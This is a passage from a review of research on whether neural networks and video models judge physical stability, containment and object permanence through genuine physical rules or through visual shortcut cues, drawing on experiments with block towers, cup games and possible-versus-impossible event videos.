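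Lerer and colleagues conclude that the network relies on relevant local features of the picture. That conclusion is reasonable, but a network could use such features without applying the centre-of-mass rule. A network that used the overlap rule, which checks only that each block rests more than halfway on the one below, would also be sensitive to the joints between blocks and handle towers of a new height.

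### Towers one block shorter

The towers in a second experiment can be used to test the networks against the overlap rule. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016) trained networks on 200,000 pictures of four-block towers. LeNet, a small network originally built to read handwritten digits, correctly judged 90.1% of 1,000 new towers. The larger AlexNet scored 91.9%, or 94.6% with pretraining.

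Zhang and colleagues shifted each block from the one below by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.29 block widths, which makes half the towers fall. Under the overlap rule, a tower should stand if every block's centre lies over the block below. If the shifts in the two horizontal directions are independent, about 59% of the towers pass this rule. About 45% of all towers pass it and stand, and about 37% fail it and fall, so the rule is right for about 82%. All three networks were clearly more accurate than that, so they must have used information about several blocks together, not only whether each block's centre lay over the one below.

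Zhang and colleagues tested the same networks on 200 three-block towers and 200 five-block towers. Whatever the networks had learned did not work on these shorter towers.

| Judge | Three blocks | Four blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 50.5% | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| AlexNet | 52.5% | 89.5% | 65.5% |
| AlexNet with pretraining | 51.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Simulation model | 72.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
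| People | 76.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% |

A three-block tower has one fewer joint to check, so a network that applied either the overlap rule or the centre-of-mass rule at every joint should have judged it more accurately. One possible reason for the failure is that shorter towers need larger shifts for half of them to fall. A network trained on the smaller shifts of four-block towers might then have predicted that nearly every three-block tower would fall, and so scored about 50%. The percentages can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the networks mistook stable towers for unstable ones or the reverse.

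PhysNet had successfully judged three-block towers after training only on towers of two and four blocks. The most obvious of many differences between the two experiments is that Lerer and colleagues trained on more than one height. Training only on four-block towers does not favor a rule that works for all heights over one that works only for four.

The simulation model in the table represents a theory that people make such judgements using an "intuitive physics engine" in the mind, which works somewhat like the software that moves objects in a video game. It roughly simulates the scene several times, with small errors, and bases the judgement on the outcomes. Zhang and colleagues' version estimates the blocks' positions from three views, then simulates the tower 20 times with random errors in the positions and random shaking of the base. Zhang and colleagues chose the amounts of error and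 shaking that best reproduced people's answers. Without either, the model was right 94.2% of the time.

People in this experiment were right about 92.9% of the unstable four-block towers but only 38.0% of the stable ones, because a carefully balanced tower looks as if it is about to fall. The simulation model had the same bias, scoring 99.0% and 40.7%, because a small simulated nudge can knock over a balanced tower but rarely stabilizes an unstable one. The networks were about equally accurate on both kinds. LeNet was right 93% of the time even on stable towers that leaned so far that people consistently expected them to fall.

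Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks don't judge towers as people do. It is not evidence that the networks took a shortcut, because a program that calculated centres of mass perfectly would also make none of the human errors. The chance-level scores on three-block towers are better evidence that the networks learned a rule tied to the training data.

### How ShapeStacks removes simple cues

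Groth and colleagues, whose stability rule for stacks appears in the first section, designed their ShapeStacks dataset to make simple cues less useful. The stacks have two to six objects, and half the stacks at each height fall, so counting the objects doesn't help. Each scene has random colours, background textures and lighting, and was recorded from 16 angles. Some stable stacks are counterbalanced, so the overlap rule gives wrong answers for them.

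About half of the dataset contains only cubes, and the other half mixes boxes, cylinders and spheres. Every unstable stack has exactly one fault, either a misplaced centre of mass or an object resting on a curved surface. Groth and colleagues made the two faults equally common, which limits how well a network can do by detecting only one of them, but shape is still informative. In the mixed-shape half, a network that answered "falls" whenever something rested on a curved surface, and "stands" otherwise, would be right about all the stable stacks and half of the unstable ones. It would score 75% without judging whether anything was off-centre.

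The 2023 review *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* lists the scores of the best network, Inception v4, on a simulated test containing all the shapes and on the real towers of Lerer and colleagues.

| Training stacks | Simulated stacks of all shapes | Real towers |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes only | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Mixed shapes | 84.9% | 66.3% |

The version trained on cubes did better on the real towers than PhysNet had. It came close to the 75% accuracy of a more complex system that reconstructs the scene and runs it through a physics engine. Groth and colleagues credit the variety of their training images. Consistent with this, pretraining on ImageNet did not help Inception v4 on real towers, though it had helped GoogLeNet a great deal. Training with random textures and lighting may have given Inception v4 the same benefit that GoogLeNet got from pretraining on photographs.

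Groth and colleagues were surprised by how well the cube-trained network did on other shapes and suggest that it had learned something about centres of mass. The 77.7% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 53% of the pictures in that test showed stacks of cubes. A network that was right 90% of the time on cubes and only 64% of the time on everything else would score about the same. A further experiment also casts doubt on the suggestion. The team used the networks to build towers in simulation, placing each object where the network judged it most stable. The cube-trained network stacked cubes decently but largely failed with varied shapes.

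To test whether Inception v4 based its predictions on the actual fault in a stack, Groth and colleagues blurred one small patch of the image at a time and found the patch that affected the prediction most. In 79.9% of unstable stacks, that patch lay in the region around the faulty object and the first object to fall. A patch chosen at random within the tower would land there 59.0% of the time, so the network beat chance by 20.9 percentage points.

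The counterweight experiment is harder to explain by a simple cue. Groth and colleagues froze an unstable stack in mid-air and had the network choose where to put one more object to keep the stack from falling. The overlap rule fails here because it would centre the new object on the one below, but the network usually succeeded. This suggests that it took several objects into account at once. It could still have used something cruder than the centre-of-mass rule, such as whether the whole stack is centred over its base.

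### Exposed edges and scrambled towers

Training on pictures of towers had adjusted the filters of all these networks. Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Human-Like Judgments of Stability Emerge from Purely Perceptual Features*, tested how much a network learns about stability from learning to recognise objects. They kept the filters of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fixed and trained only a small classifier on its features. They used 25,000 towers for each height from two to six blocks and always tested the classifier on towers of the height it was trained on. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% for two blocks to 78.6% for six, and people's fell from 94% to 79.8%. The classifier's answers for individual towers also correlated with people's (0.723) about as well as one person's did with another's (0.726).

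In a companion paper, *Shared Representations of Stability in Humans, Supervised, & Unsupervised Neural Networks*, Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) tested which visible properties of a tower predicted these answers. They measured 12 properties, including the tower's width, its height and the offsets between neighbouring blocks. The best predictor was the largest distance between any block and the average position of all the blocks above it, which explained 94.7% of the variation in the classifier's responses and 91.6% of the variation in people's.

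Conwell and colleagues call this property a perceptual feature, since a viewer can measure it in the picture without knowing about mass or gravity. But for equal cubes of uniform material, it is equivalent to the centre-of-mass rule because, as they point out, a tower falls exactly when the distance exceeds half a block width. Any accurate judge's answers will therefore follow it closely. It is more telling that the offset between neighbouring blocks predicted the answers less well, which agrees with the calculation for Zhang and colleagues' towers.

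Aulet, Konuk and Cantlon (2024), in *Humans and deep neural networks can use perceptual features to determine object stability*, followed up this work by changing how the towers looked. They trained six pretrained networks, four versions of ResNet and two of VGG, on 8,000 colour pictures of towers, then tested the networks on black-and-white pictures, on towers with a different number of blocks and from a different viewpoint. Every network stayed significantly above chance, even on line drawings and on pictures scrambled in a 10-by-10 pattern.

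The line drawings rule out an explanation based only on colour or surface texture, since they keep only the outlines. Success on scrambled pictures is harder to explain. The centre-of-mass rule depends on which block is above which and on whether successive shifts go the same way or cancel out, and scrambling destroys most of that information. A network that used only these relations should have dropped to chance. The scrambled pictures resemble the covered strings that Mayer and colleagues gave to apes, because in both cases the relation is gone but part of the familiar picture remains.

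The total length of exposed horizontal edges is one cue that could survive changes to the picture. Where a block sticks out beyond the one below, part of its bottom edge is exposed, along with an equal length of the lower block's top edge. Larger shifts make these exposed edges longer and usually make the tower less stable. Cutting the picture into pieces and shuffling them leaves most of the edges intact, so their total length barely changes. Recolouring the blocks or turning the picture into a line drawing doesn't remove the edges either.

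This cue fails on the example towers from the first section. The tower at 0.4 and 0.8 falls, although its shifts add up to only 0.8 widths, while the counterbalanced tower at 0.55 and 0.1 stands with shifts that add up to 1.0. Any rule that classifies the first as unstable because of its exposed edges must also classify the second as unstable. Aulet and colleagues did not test towers like these, where the cue conflicts with actual stability, so exposed edges are only a candidate for what their networks used.

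The result supports the conclusion that pictures of towers contain cues to stability other than the physical relation between the blocks, and that networks trained on intact towers can respond to them. It does not show that the networks judged intact towers by fragments. A score "significantly above chance" can be modest, and a network may rely mainly on the joint position of the blocks yet still get a little help from other cues when that information is gone.

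### From towers to photographs of people

Replacing the towers with a different kind of scene is an even larger change. Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, collected photographs of objects and of people in stable and unstable positions. They fed these photographs and pictures of block towers to ResNet-50, a network trained only to recognise objects. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's features as input, to separate stable from unstable scenes.

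When the probe was trained and tested on pictures of the same kind of scene, it was right 60.1% of the time for towers, 75% for objects and 71.4% for people. Its accuracy was close to chance when it was tested on a different kind of scene from the one it was trained on. A second network, VGG-16, gave similar results.

This is compatible with the results of Aulet and colleagues, whose networks coped with every change, because all of their test pictures still showed towers. Pramod and colleagues suggest that a probe may use a property that indicates stability in only one kind of scene, such as how far each block is from the centre of the block below. Repainting the blocks does not change this offset, but a photograph of a person has no blocks to measure. A probe that relies on the offset can therefore work when the appearance changes but fail when the kind of scene changes.

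The table sets out what different rules would predict for these tests.

| Basis of the verdict | Black and white | Line drawing | Scrambled | Other kinds of scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the blocks | Chance | Chance | Above chance | Chance |
| Length of exposed edges | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | Chance |
| Joint centre of the blocks above each joint | Above chance | Above chance | Chance | Chance |
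| Balance in any scene | Above chance | Above chance | Chance | Above chance |
| **Result** | **Above chance** | **Above chance** | **Above chance** | **Near chance** |

A rule based on exposed edges would fit all four results, but so would one that combines exposed edges with joint centres. The combined rule is more plausible, given how well networks do on towers that simpler rules misjudge. Even a correct rule for blocks would count as a failure in the last column, because a network that judges stacks of cubes perfectly might still have no way to apply the rule to a photograph of a person.

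The evidence in that column is thinner than in the others because it comes from only 28 photographs of objects and 28 of people. With so few, a probe with a true accuracy of 60% could easily appear to be guessing. Pramod and colleagues also chose the photographs so that the first layers of VGG-16 could not separate stable from unstable ones, within or across the two categories, which removed simple visual cues that might have helped the probe transfer. They counted a scene as unstable if a small nudge would change it, whereas the earlier studies counted a simulated tower as unstable only if it would fall by itself.

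The probe scored only 60.1% on towers, so it had little to transfer in any case. Conwell and colleagues got far higher scores from a smaller ResNet, using 25,000 towers per height and features from a layer that preserves the positions of things in the picture. Pramod and colleagues used 516 towers and the network's last layer, which sorts pictures into object categories. Their result therefore applies to networks that have only learned to recognise objects. They leave open whether a convolutional network trained extensively on natural pictures of stability would generalise.

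Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, looked more closely at the geometry that ResNet-50 picks up. Their images showed single objects tilted at the edge of a table, and the task was to judge whether each would fall to the floor or back onto the table. The answer depends on which side of the edge the object's centroid is on. The centroid is the object's geometric centre, which is also its centre of mass if the material is uniform. They trained a simple classifier on ResNet-50's features for ten objects and tested it on an eleventh. They compared it with classifiers that received the tilt and one other measurement, such as the object's height or the position of its centroid.

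ResNet-50's answers explained 80% of the variation in adults' answers and 69% of the variation in children's. But the object's centroid and height also explained most of this variation. All three predictors shared about 83% of the variation in human answers that they explained together. The network probably predicts people's answers because its features reflect the object's geometry. Centroid and height usually vary together, so the shared variation can't show which of the two matters.

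Liu and colleagues made two objects of different heights that tip at the same angle because their centroids are in the same position. The pair is a conflict item for any rule that uses height or overall shape in place of the centroid. People's estimates of the tipping angle were the same for both objects to within about a degree, but ResNet-50's wrongly differed by 8.4°.

A rule about how top-heavy an object looks probably explains ResNet-50's error better than the overreliance on height that Liu and colleagues suspect. Only their classifier that used the ratio of the object's top to its bottom erred in the same direction as the network. Their height-only classifier also told the two objects apart, but in the opposite direction from ResNet-50, with a difference of −12.6°. A single pair of objects can't settle the question, however.

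### Whether people use the same cues

If pictures of towers contain such good visual cues, people might use them too. The main alternative is that people use an intuitive physics engine, and researchers now cite the networks as evidence in this dispute.

One argument for simulation is that people can judge towers of three, four or five blocks without special training, as well as objects and people they have never seen. Huang and Liu (2024), in *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*, add that a stack of ten blocks can have at least 10⁵⁰ arrangements, far too many for anyone to have learned by seeing them. This is a good argument against memory for whole towers, but a weak one against visual cues, because a rule about edges or centroids also applies to arrangements that nobody has seen. The networks in these experiments correctly judged thousands of new arrangements.

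The other main evidence comes from human errors. Huang and Liu showed ten people simulated collapses in which gravity pulled at a slant. People often accepted a collapse as normal even when the slant was 20°. They then built a simulator that draws the direction of gravity at random from the range people had accepted. A simulator with exactly vertical gravity rated stacks as more stable than people did. Varying the direction removed nearly all of this difference and also explained why tall objects look more likely to fall than short ones.

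Like the bias that Zhang and colleagues found, this fits simulation but doesn't require it. Suppose a person compares the average position of the blocks above each joint with the edge of the block below, and measures both a little inaccurately. In a stable tower with several joints, one will often look past the limit, so the person will expect a fall. An unstable tower looks stable only if every faulty joint happens to look safe. Inaccurate measurement therefore pushes answers towards "falls" without any simulated motion.

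Pramod and colleagues scanned the brains of thirteen people who were watching for repeated pictures and had not been told to think about stability. They compared two areas. The first was the ventral pathway, the part of the visual system that recognises objects. Convolutional networks predict its activity fairly well. The second was a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that are more active when people predict where a tower will fall than when they judge its colours.

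Activity in the ventral pathway distinguished stable from unstable scenes within each kind of photograph but not across kinds, much like the probe on ResNet-50. In the frontal and parietal regions, the difference between stable and unstable scenes carried over from photographs of objects to photographs of people. It did not carry over to photographs of people in danger from animals, so a general sense of danger probably doesn't explain it. These regions were also more active for physically unstable scenes, as expected if people simulate a coming fall.

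The carry-over is good evidence that the human brain registers stability in a more general way than these networks do. It is weaker evidence for simulation, because a brain region could signal that something lacks support without simulating what happens next. Pramod and colleagues call the higher activity preliminary evidence and note that the regions overlap with a network that becomes active in many demanding tasks. The experiment also had only thirteen participants because the pandemic cut it short.

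Researchers who think people rely on perceptual cues reply that people can judge stability when they have little time or reason to simulate. Conwell and colleagues showed people towers for a quarter of a second before covering them, and people still judged 66% to 77% correctly, depending on the tower's height. People are much more accurate with unlimited time, and the improvement could come from simulation or from a better look at the tower.

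Aulet and colleagues showed ten people a picture of an upside-down tower and then had them pick the identical picture from a pair. The participants were slower when the wrong picture had the same stability as the right one. Since nobody had asked about falling and the towers were upside down, Aulet and colleagues argue that people saw features that go with stability and did not simulate anything. The experiment shows that stable towers look alike to people in some way, but it can't show that people use this likeness when asked whether a tower will fall.

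Liu and colleagues argue that the centroid is enough to explain how people judge a single tilted object, and that simulation is therefore unnecessary for that task. They accept that people may need simulation for several objects, or for objects whose mass isn't where it seems to be. A cube with a hidden lead weight would separate geometry from mass, because it looks like any other cube but balances differently. The towers in the Zhang, Groth and Conwell studies can't separate the two, because all their blocks are uniform.

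## Telling an object inside a container from one hidden behind it

A ball in a cup and a ball just behind the cup can look almost the same from the front, because in both cases the cup hides all but the top of the ball. Seen from slightly above, the far rim of the cup passes behind a ball inside the cup and in front of a ball behind it. This clue disappears when the cup is viewed from the level of the rim. But if someone pushes the cup, the ball inside moves with it, while the ball behind stays where it was.

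Containment is harder to judge from surface cues than the balance of a tower. A network can judge whether a tower of uniform blocks is balanced from the blocks' outlines, but the outlines of a cup and a ball don't show whether the ball is inside the cup or behind it. To tell the difference, the network has to work out depth or to have seen how the ball got there.

*ESI-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in simulated rooms, includes one that asks whether a small object is inside a transparent container or behind it. When the object is behind the container, the camera starts where the container hides it as much as possible, so the starting direction depends on where the object lies. When the object is inside, the camera always starts from the same direction. A network trained on such scenes might learn to answer from the background.

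### Four relations in three settings

Pramod, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2024), in *Unlike Brains, Pre-trained CNNs do not Encode Current or Predicted Object Contact*, compared containing and hiding across different settings. They made 768 clips, each 1.5 seconds long, in which a base object contains, supports, is attached to or merely hides a second object. In one setting, a hand puts the second object in place. In another, the second object is already there and a hand moves the base object back and forth, showing whether the second moves with it. In the third, which is computer-generated, there is no hand and a ball rolls into the base object.

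The team fed the clips to VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained to classify objects in photographs, and 3D-ResNeXt-101, one pretrained to classify actions in videos. They trained linear classifiers on the networks' features in one setting and tested them in another. One classifier had to separate the three kinds of contact from hiding, and another had to separate containing from hiding, the two relations that look most alike. Guessing would score 50%.

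| Task, in a setting the classifier had not seen | VGG-16 | 3D-ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact or hiding | 55.9% | 59.4% |
| Containing or hiding | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Collision or near miss | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Collision or near miss, before it happens | 51.0% | 53.1% |

VGG-16 accepts only still images, so the team averaged its features over the frames of each clip. Averaging could blur the relation, but using only the frame that showed it most clearly gave no better results (54.2% and 54.5%).

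The last two rows of the table come from 96 other clips, in which an object rolls or flies towards another and hits or misses it. Half of these clips stop before the outcome. A classifier trained on complete clips of rolling objects should also have recognised hits by thrown objects and foreseen hits in the unfinished clips, but it did neither. Each classifier had only 24 clips to learn from, however, so these two rows are weak evidence about what the networks' features contain.

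The results for containing and hiding make it unlikely that the tested layer of either network carries a general signal for containment that a simple classifier can learn from one setting. They don't show that the networks use a shortcut, because Pramod and colleagues report no scores for a classifier trained and tested in the same setting. The features may not separate containing from hiding even within one setting, whereas in Pramod's 2022 experiment on stability, the classifier worked on the kind of photograph it was trained on.

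The features came from the next-to-last layer, which in VGG-16 no longer keeps a map of where things are in the picture. Such a layer could lose details like whether a rim passes in front of a ball or behind it. An earlier layer might have preserved this detail, and a more flexible classifier might have found it. Both networks are also old and were trained on other tasks, and the team leaves open whether training on contact would help. The settings also differ in more than appearance, since a hand lowering an object into a cup and a ball hitting the cup are different events.

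The comparison with people is based on the team's brain scans, which showed that activity in regions linked to physical judgement distinguished contact from hiding across all three settings. That study was unpublished at the time.

### Objects that a cone covers and carries

A tracking task tests containment directly by having the network locate an object after its container has moved. For *CATER*, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019) made 5,500 videos of coloured shapes moving around a table, including a small golden object called the snitch. A cone can cover the snitch and slide away with it, and a larger cone can then cover the first. The network must name the square of a 6-by-6 grid where the snitch ends up.

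A standard tracker, which follows an object by matching its appearance in each new frame, was right in 33.9% of the videos. The best network, which combined features from many frames in order, reached 60.2%. Both did worse when the snitch ended up under a cone, and the tracker's accuracy fell more. The tracker has no rule for switching from following a covered object to following its cover.

These scores mix videos that need such a rule with videos that don't, because the snitch is often in plain view at the end. Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, therefore made 14,000 similar videos and labelled the snitch in every frame as visible, behind something, under a still cone or under a moving cone. Each method's score is the area shared by its predicted box and the true box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes cover, so 100 is a perfect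 match.

| Method | Visible | Behind an object | Under a still cone | Under a moving cone | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, restarted on the covering object | 90.3 | 53.6 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 71.2 |
| Follow the object nearest the last known place | 90.1 | 47.0 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 76.9 |
| Transformer | 90.8 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 28.3 | 80.3 |
| OPNet | 88.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 56.0 | 81.9 |

The transformer, a network that learns which of its inputs to relate to each other, did well when the cone stayed still but poorly when it moved. In an example that Shamsian and colleagues describe, it kept predicting the place where the snitch was last seen. That rule works only while the cone is still, so frames with a still cone are aligned items for it and frames with a moving cone are conflict items. Moving cones account for only about 4% of the frames, so the failure has little effect on the transformer's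 overall score, which is less than two points below the best.

The hand-written rule in the second row has the opposite weakness. It follows whatever object is nearest to where the snitch disappeared, whether the snitch is inside that object or behind it. This works when the snitch is under a moving cone but fails when the snitch is behind an object that then moves away.

OPNet, the network built by Shamsian and colleagues, has one part that chooses which visible object to follow and another that estimates where the snitch is. To measure what the second part adds, they gave the network the exact positions of all visible objects, which ruled out vision errors. Without the second part, OPNet scored 78.3 when the snitch was under a moving cone but only 19.4 when it was behind another object. With the second part, it scored 76.4 and 67.8. A network can learn to follow a cover and still be poor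 at telling whether the cover contains anything.

OPNet's design alone was not enough to produce the containment rule. The scores above come from training that gave the network the snitch's position even when the snitch was hidden. When the team gave the position only in frames where the snitch was visible, and penalised predictions that jumped from one frame to the next, the network's score under moving cones dropped to 27.5, about the same as the transformer's. The penalty itself favours predicting that a hidden object stays still.

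Shamsian and colleagues give no separate score for nested cones, so the evidence on nested containers is two example videos. In one, an orange cone covered the snitch, then a larger golden cone covered the orange cone and carried it away, and OPNet tracked the snitch correctly. In the other, OPNet switched to the wrong cone, which covered a blue ball, and followed the ball when that cone lifted. OPNet had apparently learned that a covered object moves with its cone, but had lost track of which cone covered the snitch.

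The parts of OPNet that track objects receive only each object's position, size and visibility, so colour can't explain its success. *Hopper* (2021) counts 193 kinds of object in CATER, and only the cones can contain anything. A network that works from pixels could use this easier cue, learning that cones carry things without learning anything about hollows or openings, and no CATER video would reveal this shortcut.

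### Cup games with identical cups

For current models, evidence on containment is thinner than on support. Several datasets include containment but don't test whether a model recognizes containment itself or only its usual appearance. In *SPACE*, Duan, Yu and Tan simulated 5,000 scenes of objects dropped over a wine glass, a glass, a mug, a pot or a box, and recorded which objects ended up inside. They used the videos only to train a network to predict future frames, not to judge containment. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) has separate questions about containment, support and hiding, but its containment questions also cover objects lying on a surface. A typical one is whether a visible mug is in the cabinet, on the table, in the sink or on the shelf. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) ranks fourteen video models on scenes with containers and places Wan 3.0 Prime first, but a ranking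 can't show whether even the top model keeps track of what is inside.

Cup games come closer to testing this distinction. A ball goes under one of several cups, someone swaps the cups, and the player has to say where the ball is. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, examined 189 filmed cup games from the Perception Test, a collection of videos for testing AI models. In many, one cup was transparent or looked different from the others. After they removed those games, Gemini-3-Pro scored 36.45% on the remaining 107, and 30.77% on the 65 games with exactly three cups and at least one swap. Guessing among three cups would score 33.3%.

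Liu and Lee contrast this with a score of 80% "on the full dataset" and conclude that the model had relied on appearance. But the two scores can't be compared so directly. If each game has one question, even a perfect score on the 82 removed games would bring the total for all 189 to only 64%. The 80% therefore probably refers to the whole Perception Test, most of which has nothing to do with cups, and the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the odd-looking cups helped the model.

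A transparent cup leaves the ball visible, so a model can find it without understanding containment. If the ball is under a single red cup among white ones, the model can easily find the right cup again, but it must still know that the ball moved with the cup. Games with cups of different colours would therefore be a purer test of containment than games with identical cups, which also require careful tracking.

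Liu and Lee then generated their own games, in which three identical cups change places five times. All the models they tested scored close to chance. Most were nearly perfect with no swaps, but scores fell sharply with a single swap. This looks like the transformer's shortcut of choosing the last place where the snitch was visible. With three cups and random swaps, that shortcut would be right a third of the time, the same as guessing. With two cups, an odd number of swaps always leaves the ball on the other side, so a model using the shortcut would score 0% after five swaps. The models scored around 50% with two cups, which suggests guessing, provided that these games also had five swaps.

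In some of their written reasoning, the models apply the containment rule correctly. Gemini-3-Pro correctly inferred that swapping the cup holding the ball with the middle cup would put the ball in the middle, but it failed because it was wrong about which cups had moved.

Newer models do much better with extended reasoning. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on the same kind of game. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 96% of games with five swaps but only 34% of games with 16, while GPT-6 Sol scored 84% and 78%. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol was at chance on both. Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to the number of steps. Each swap has to be combined with the result of the one before, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of these steps before it answers. In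 a model they had fine-tuned on the game, the first layer where a linear probe could read the ball's position was about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps no layers were left.

A low score on a long cup game is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand containment. A high score is also incomplete evidence that it does, because none of these games includes a ball that is behind a cup when the cup moves away.

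### A ball in a closed box and a coin in a hand

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used simpler scenes that need no counting. A box closes over a ball, stays put or slides, and opens again within three seconds. They tested V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder turns video into features and whose predictor fills in the features of hidden regions. They hid the inside of the opened box and checked whether the predicted features were closer to those of a box with a ball or those of an empty box.

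For the version of V-JEPA 2 examined most closely, the prediction was closer to a box with a ball in at most 5% of scenes when the box had moved, and at most 17% when it had stayed put. The predictor made little use of the encoder's information about the ball, although a linear probe on the encoder's features for the closed box could detect whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy.

Xie and Alanwar found that Cosmos, a model that generates video piece by piece, predicted that a ball would still be in a box that stayed put but not in one that moved. When they compared the moving box with a box that had never held a ball, Cosmos appeared to predict a ball in the moving box in at least 90% of scenes. The share dropped to 53% after one second and 23% after two when they instead compared it with scenes in which the ball left the picture just as the box closed. The first comparison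 was misleading because Cosmos predicted a ball somewhere in the scene after one had appeared, whether or not it was in the box.

Brief training on computer-generated boxes of random colours and sizes changed V-JEPA 2's predictions. For both still and moving boxes, it now predicted the ball in 100% of the scenes where the ball should have been present, and in at most 2% of the scenes where the box should have been empty. With backgrounds taken from real video, it still predicted the ball in 85% to 97% of scenes. This is the closest recent work comes to varying containment and appearance independently, but the same software drew the boxes for training and testing, and no scene had a ball behind the box.

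Xie and Alanwar found a clear shortcut in a model trained on videos of real hands closing and reopening. They digitally added a coin to the open palm. In the training clips, the coin either stayed in the hand or was never there. After training, the model predicted a coin in 75% of new clips in which the hand had closed over one, and in 100% of those in which the coin had visibly gone before the hand closed. It had learned that a hand that once held a coin will reveal one when it opens, which was true in every training clip that showed a coin.

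Retraining the encoder on the same two kinds of clip left this error at 100%. Adding clips in which the coin disappears before the hand closes reduced it to 33%, and also adding the computer-generated boxes reduced it to 0%. Only three of the test clips showed a coin disappearing, so the 33% represents a single clip.

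## Video models tested with possible and impossible events

Researchers can test a model that predicts the next frames of a video on physics without asking it questions. A violation-of-expectation test checks whether the model's prediction error is higher for an impossible event than for a matched possible one. If the model has never trained on the test's videos, it can't have learned their particular quirks, but its score can still reflect a cue other than the physical violation that makes the impossible videos harder to predict.

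### From prediction error to a score

The model receives a few frames and predicts the ones that follow. Software compares the prediction with what the video really shows, and the size of the difference is the model's surprise at that moment. The procedure then moves a little further along the video and repeats. In the version that Garrido and colleagues used, the prediction at time $t$ is a list of numbers $\hat{z}_{t,i}$, the video supplies the true numbers $z_{t,i}$, and the surprise is

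$$S_t = \sum_i \left|\hat{z}_{t,i} - z_{t,i}\right|$$

The surprise for the whole video is either the average of these values or the largest of them.

The numbers can be pixel colours or features. A model that predicts pixels makes an error for every leaf or ripple it puts in the wrong place, even when nobody could have predicted the right place. V-JEPA, which Garrido and colleagues tested, predicts features, as does its successor V-JEPA 2 in the closed-box experiment. V-JEPA's encoder and predictor train together, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details. But a detail the encoder has dropped can't cause any surprise.

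The model gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video. If its surprise is unrelated to physics, it will get half the pairs right on average, so chance accuracy is 50%.

Surprise also depends on how busy the scene is and how fast things move. This part of the surprise cancels out when researchers compare two videos of the same scene. On one set of simulated videos about vanishing objects, V-JEPA's average surprise was around 0.57, and it was only about 0.008 higher for the impossible video in a pair than for the possible one. Using average surprise, the largest V-JEPA model misjudged 0.28% of the pairs in the private test set. The error rate rose to 38.3% when Garrido and colleagues compared impossible videos with possible ones from other scenes, and fell to 19.2% when they used each video's largest surprise instead of its average.

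The model therefore detects a vanished object very reliably when it has a nearly identical video for comparison, and much less reliably without one. A robot that has to notice something odd in a single video stream has no such video to compare.

### Which cues the matching removes

Even when the two videos in a pair differ only in the impossible event, one cue remains. If every impossible video shows a ball passing through a brick and every possible one shows it bouncing off, a model that simply predicts balls poorly when they keep rolling would get every pair right.

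IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated videos, avoids this by using four videos per scene. Its successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the design with a silver ball rolling down a path.

| | Ball keeps its course | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| **Brick in the way** | Impossible | Possible |
| **No brick** | Possible | Impossible |

Each course is possible in one row and impossible in the other. A model that always assigns more surprise to a change of course gets the lower pair right and the upper pair wrong, so it scores 50%. To do better, it has to combine the ball's course with whether the brick is present. In the terms used for block towers, each scene contains one aligned pair and one conflict pair for any cue based only on the course.

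Even careful matching can leave cues, such as an abrupt change in the picture. If a ball vanishes in plain view, a model can detect the change without representing the ball as a lasting object. Hiding the change behind a screen removes this cue. When Garrido and colleagues compared videos from different scenes, a smaller V-JEPA model had an error rate of 25.5% when objects vanished or appeared in view and 47.8%, close to guessing, when a screen hid the change. The larger model's error rates were 8.0% and 28.1%. People also made more errors with the screen (30%, compared with 18% without it), so a gap of this kind doesn't prove that a model uses the abrupt change.

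A second surviving cue is unequal difficulty, where the impossible video can be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to what makes it impossible. InfLevel, a benchmark of filmed events, has a gravity test that begins with a clip showing whether a container has a bottom. In a later clip, an object dropped into the container either stays there or comes out below. V-JEPA can take in only three or four seconds at a time, so it can't use the opening clip. Garrido and colleagues therefore tried relabelling the videos as if every cup had a bottom. This raised V-JEPA's score, but it also raised the scores of untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues point out that an object that falls through the cup bounces on the table, which is harder to predict than an object that stays where it is.

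Tiny differences between video files can also affect a model's answer. Garrido and colleagues note that the simulator behind IntPhys aligns the videos in a pair pixel by pixel and stores each frame separately, which avoids compression errors. In filmed pairs, the lighting varies slightly. For IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues made three versions of some scenes, with differences that people hardly notice, such as drifting clouds, so that researchers can check whether a model's answer changes.

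Testers can also raise a score unintentionally. Garrido and colleagues varied how many frames V-JEPA sees before it predicts, and for each physical property they kept the number that gave the best score on the test itself. They say this shows the best performance a model can reach. Even a model that guesses will usually get above 50% if testers keep only the best of several noisy scores. Untrained networks are therefore a better baseline than 50%, because they also pick up some of the cues that the matching missed.

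### Four support rules in a small video model

In a 2023 experiment, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues applied the test directly to support. They asked whether a network acquires the rules in the same order that Baillargeon found in infants: contact, type of contact, overlap and then shape.

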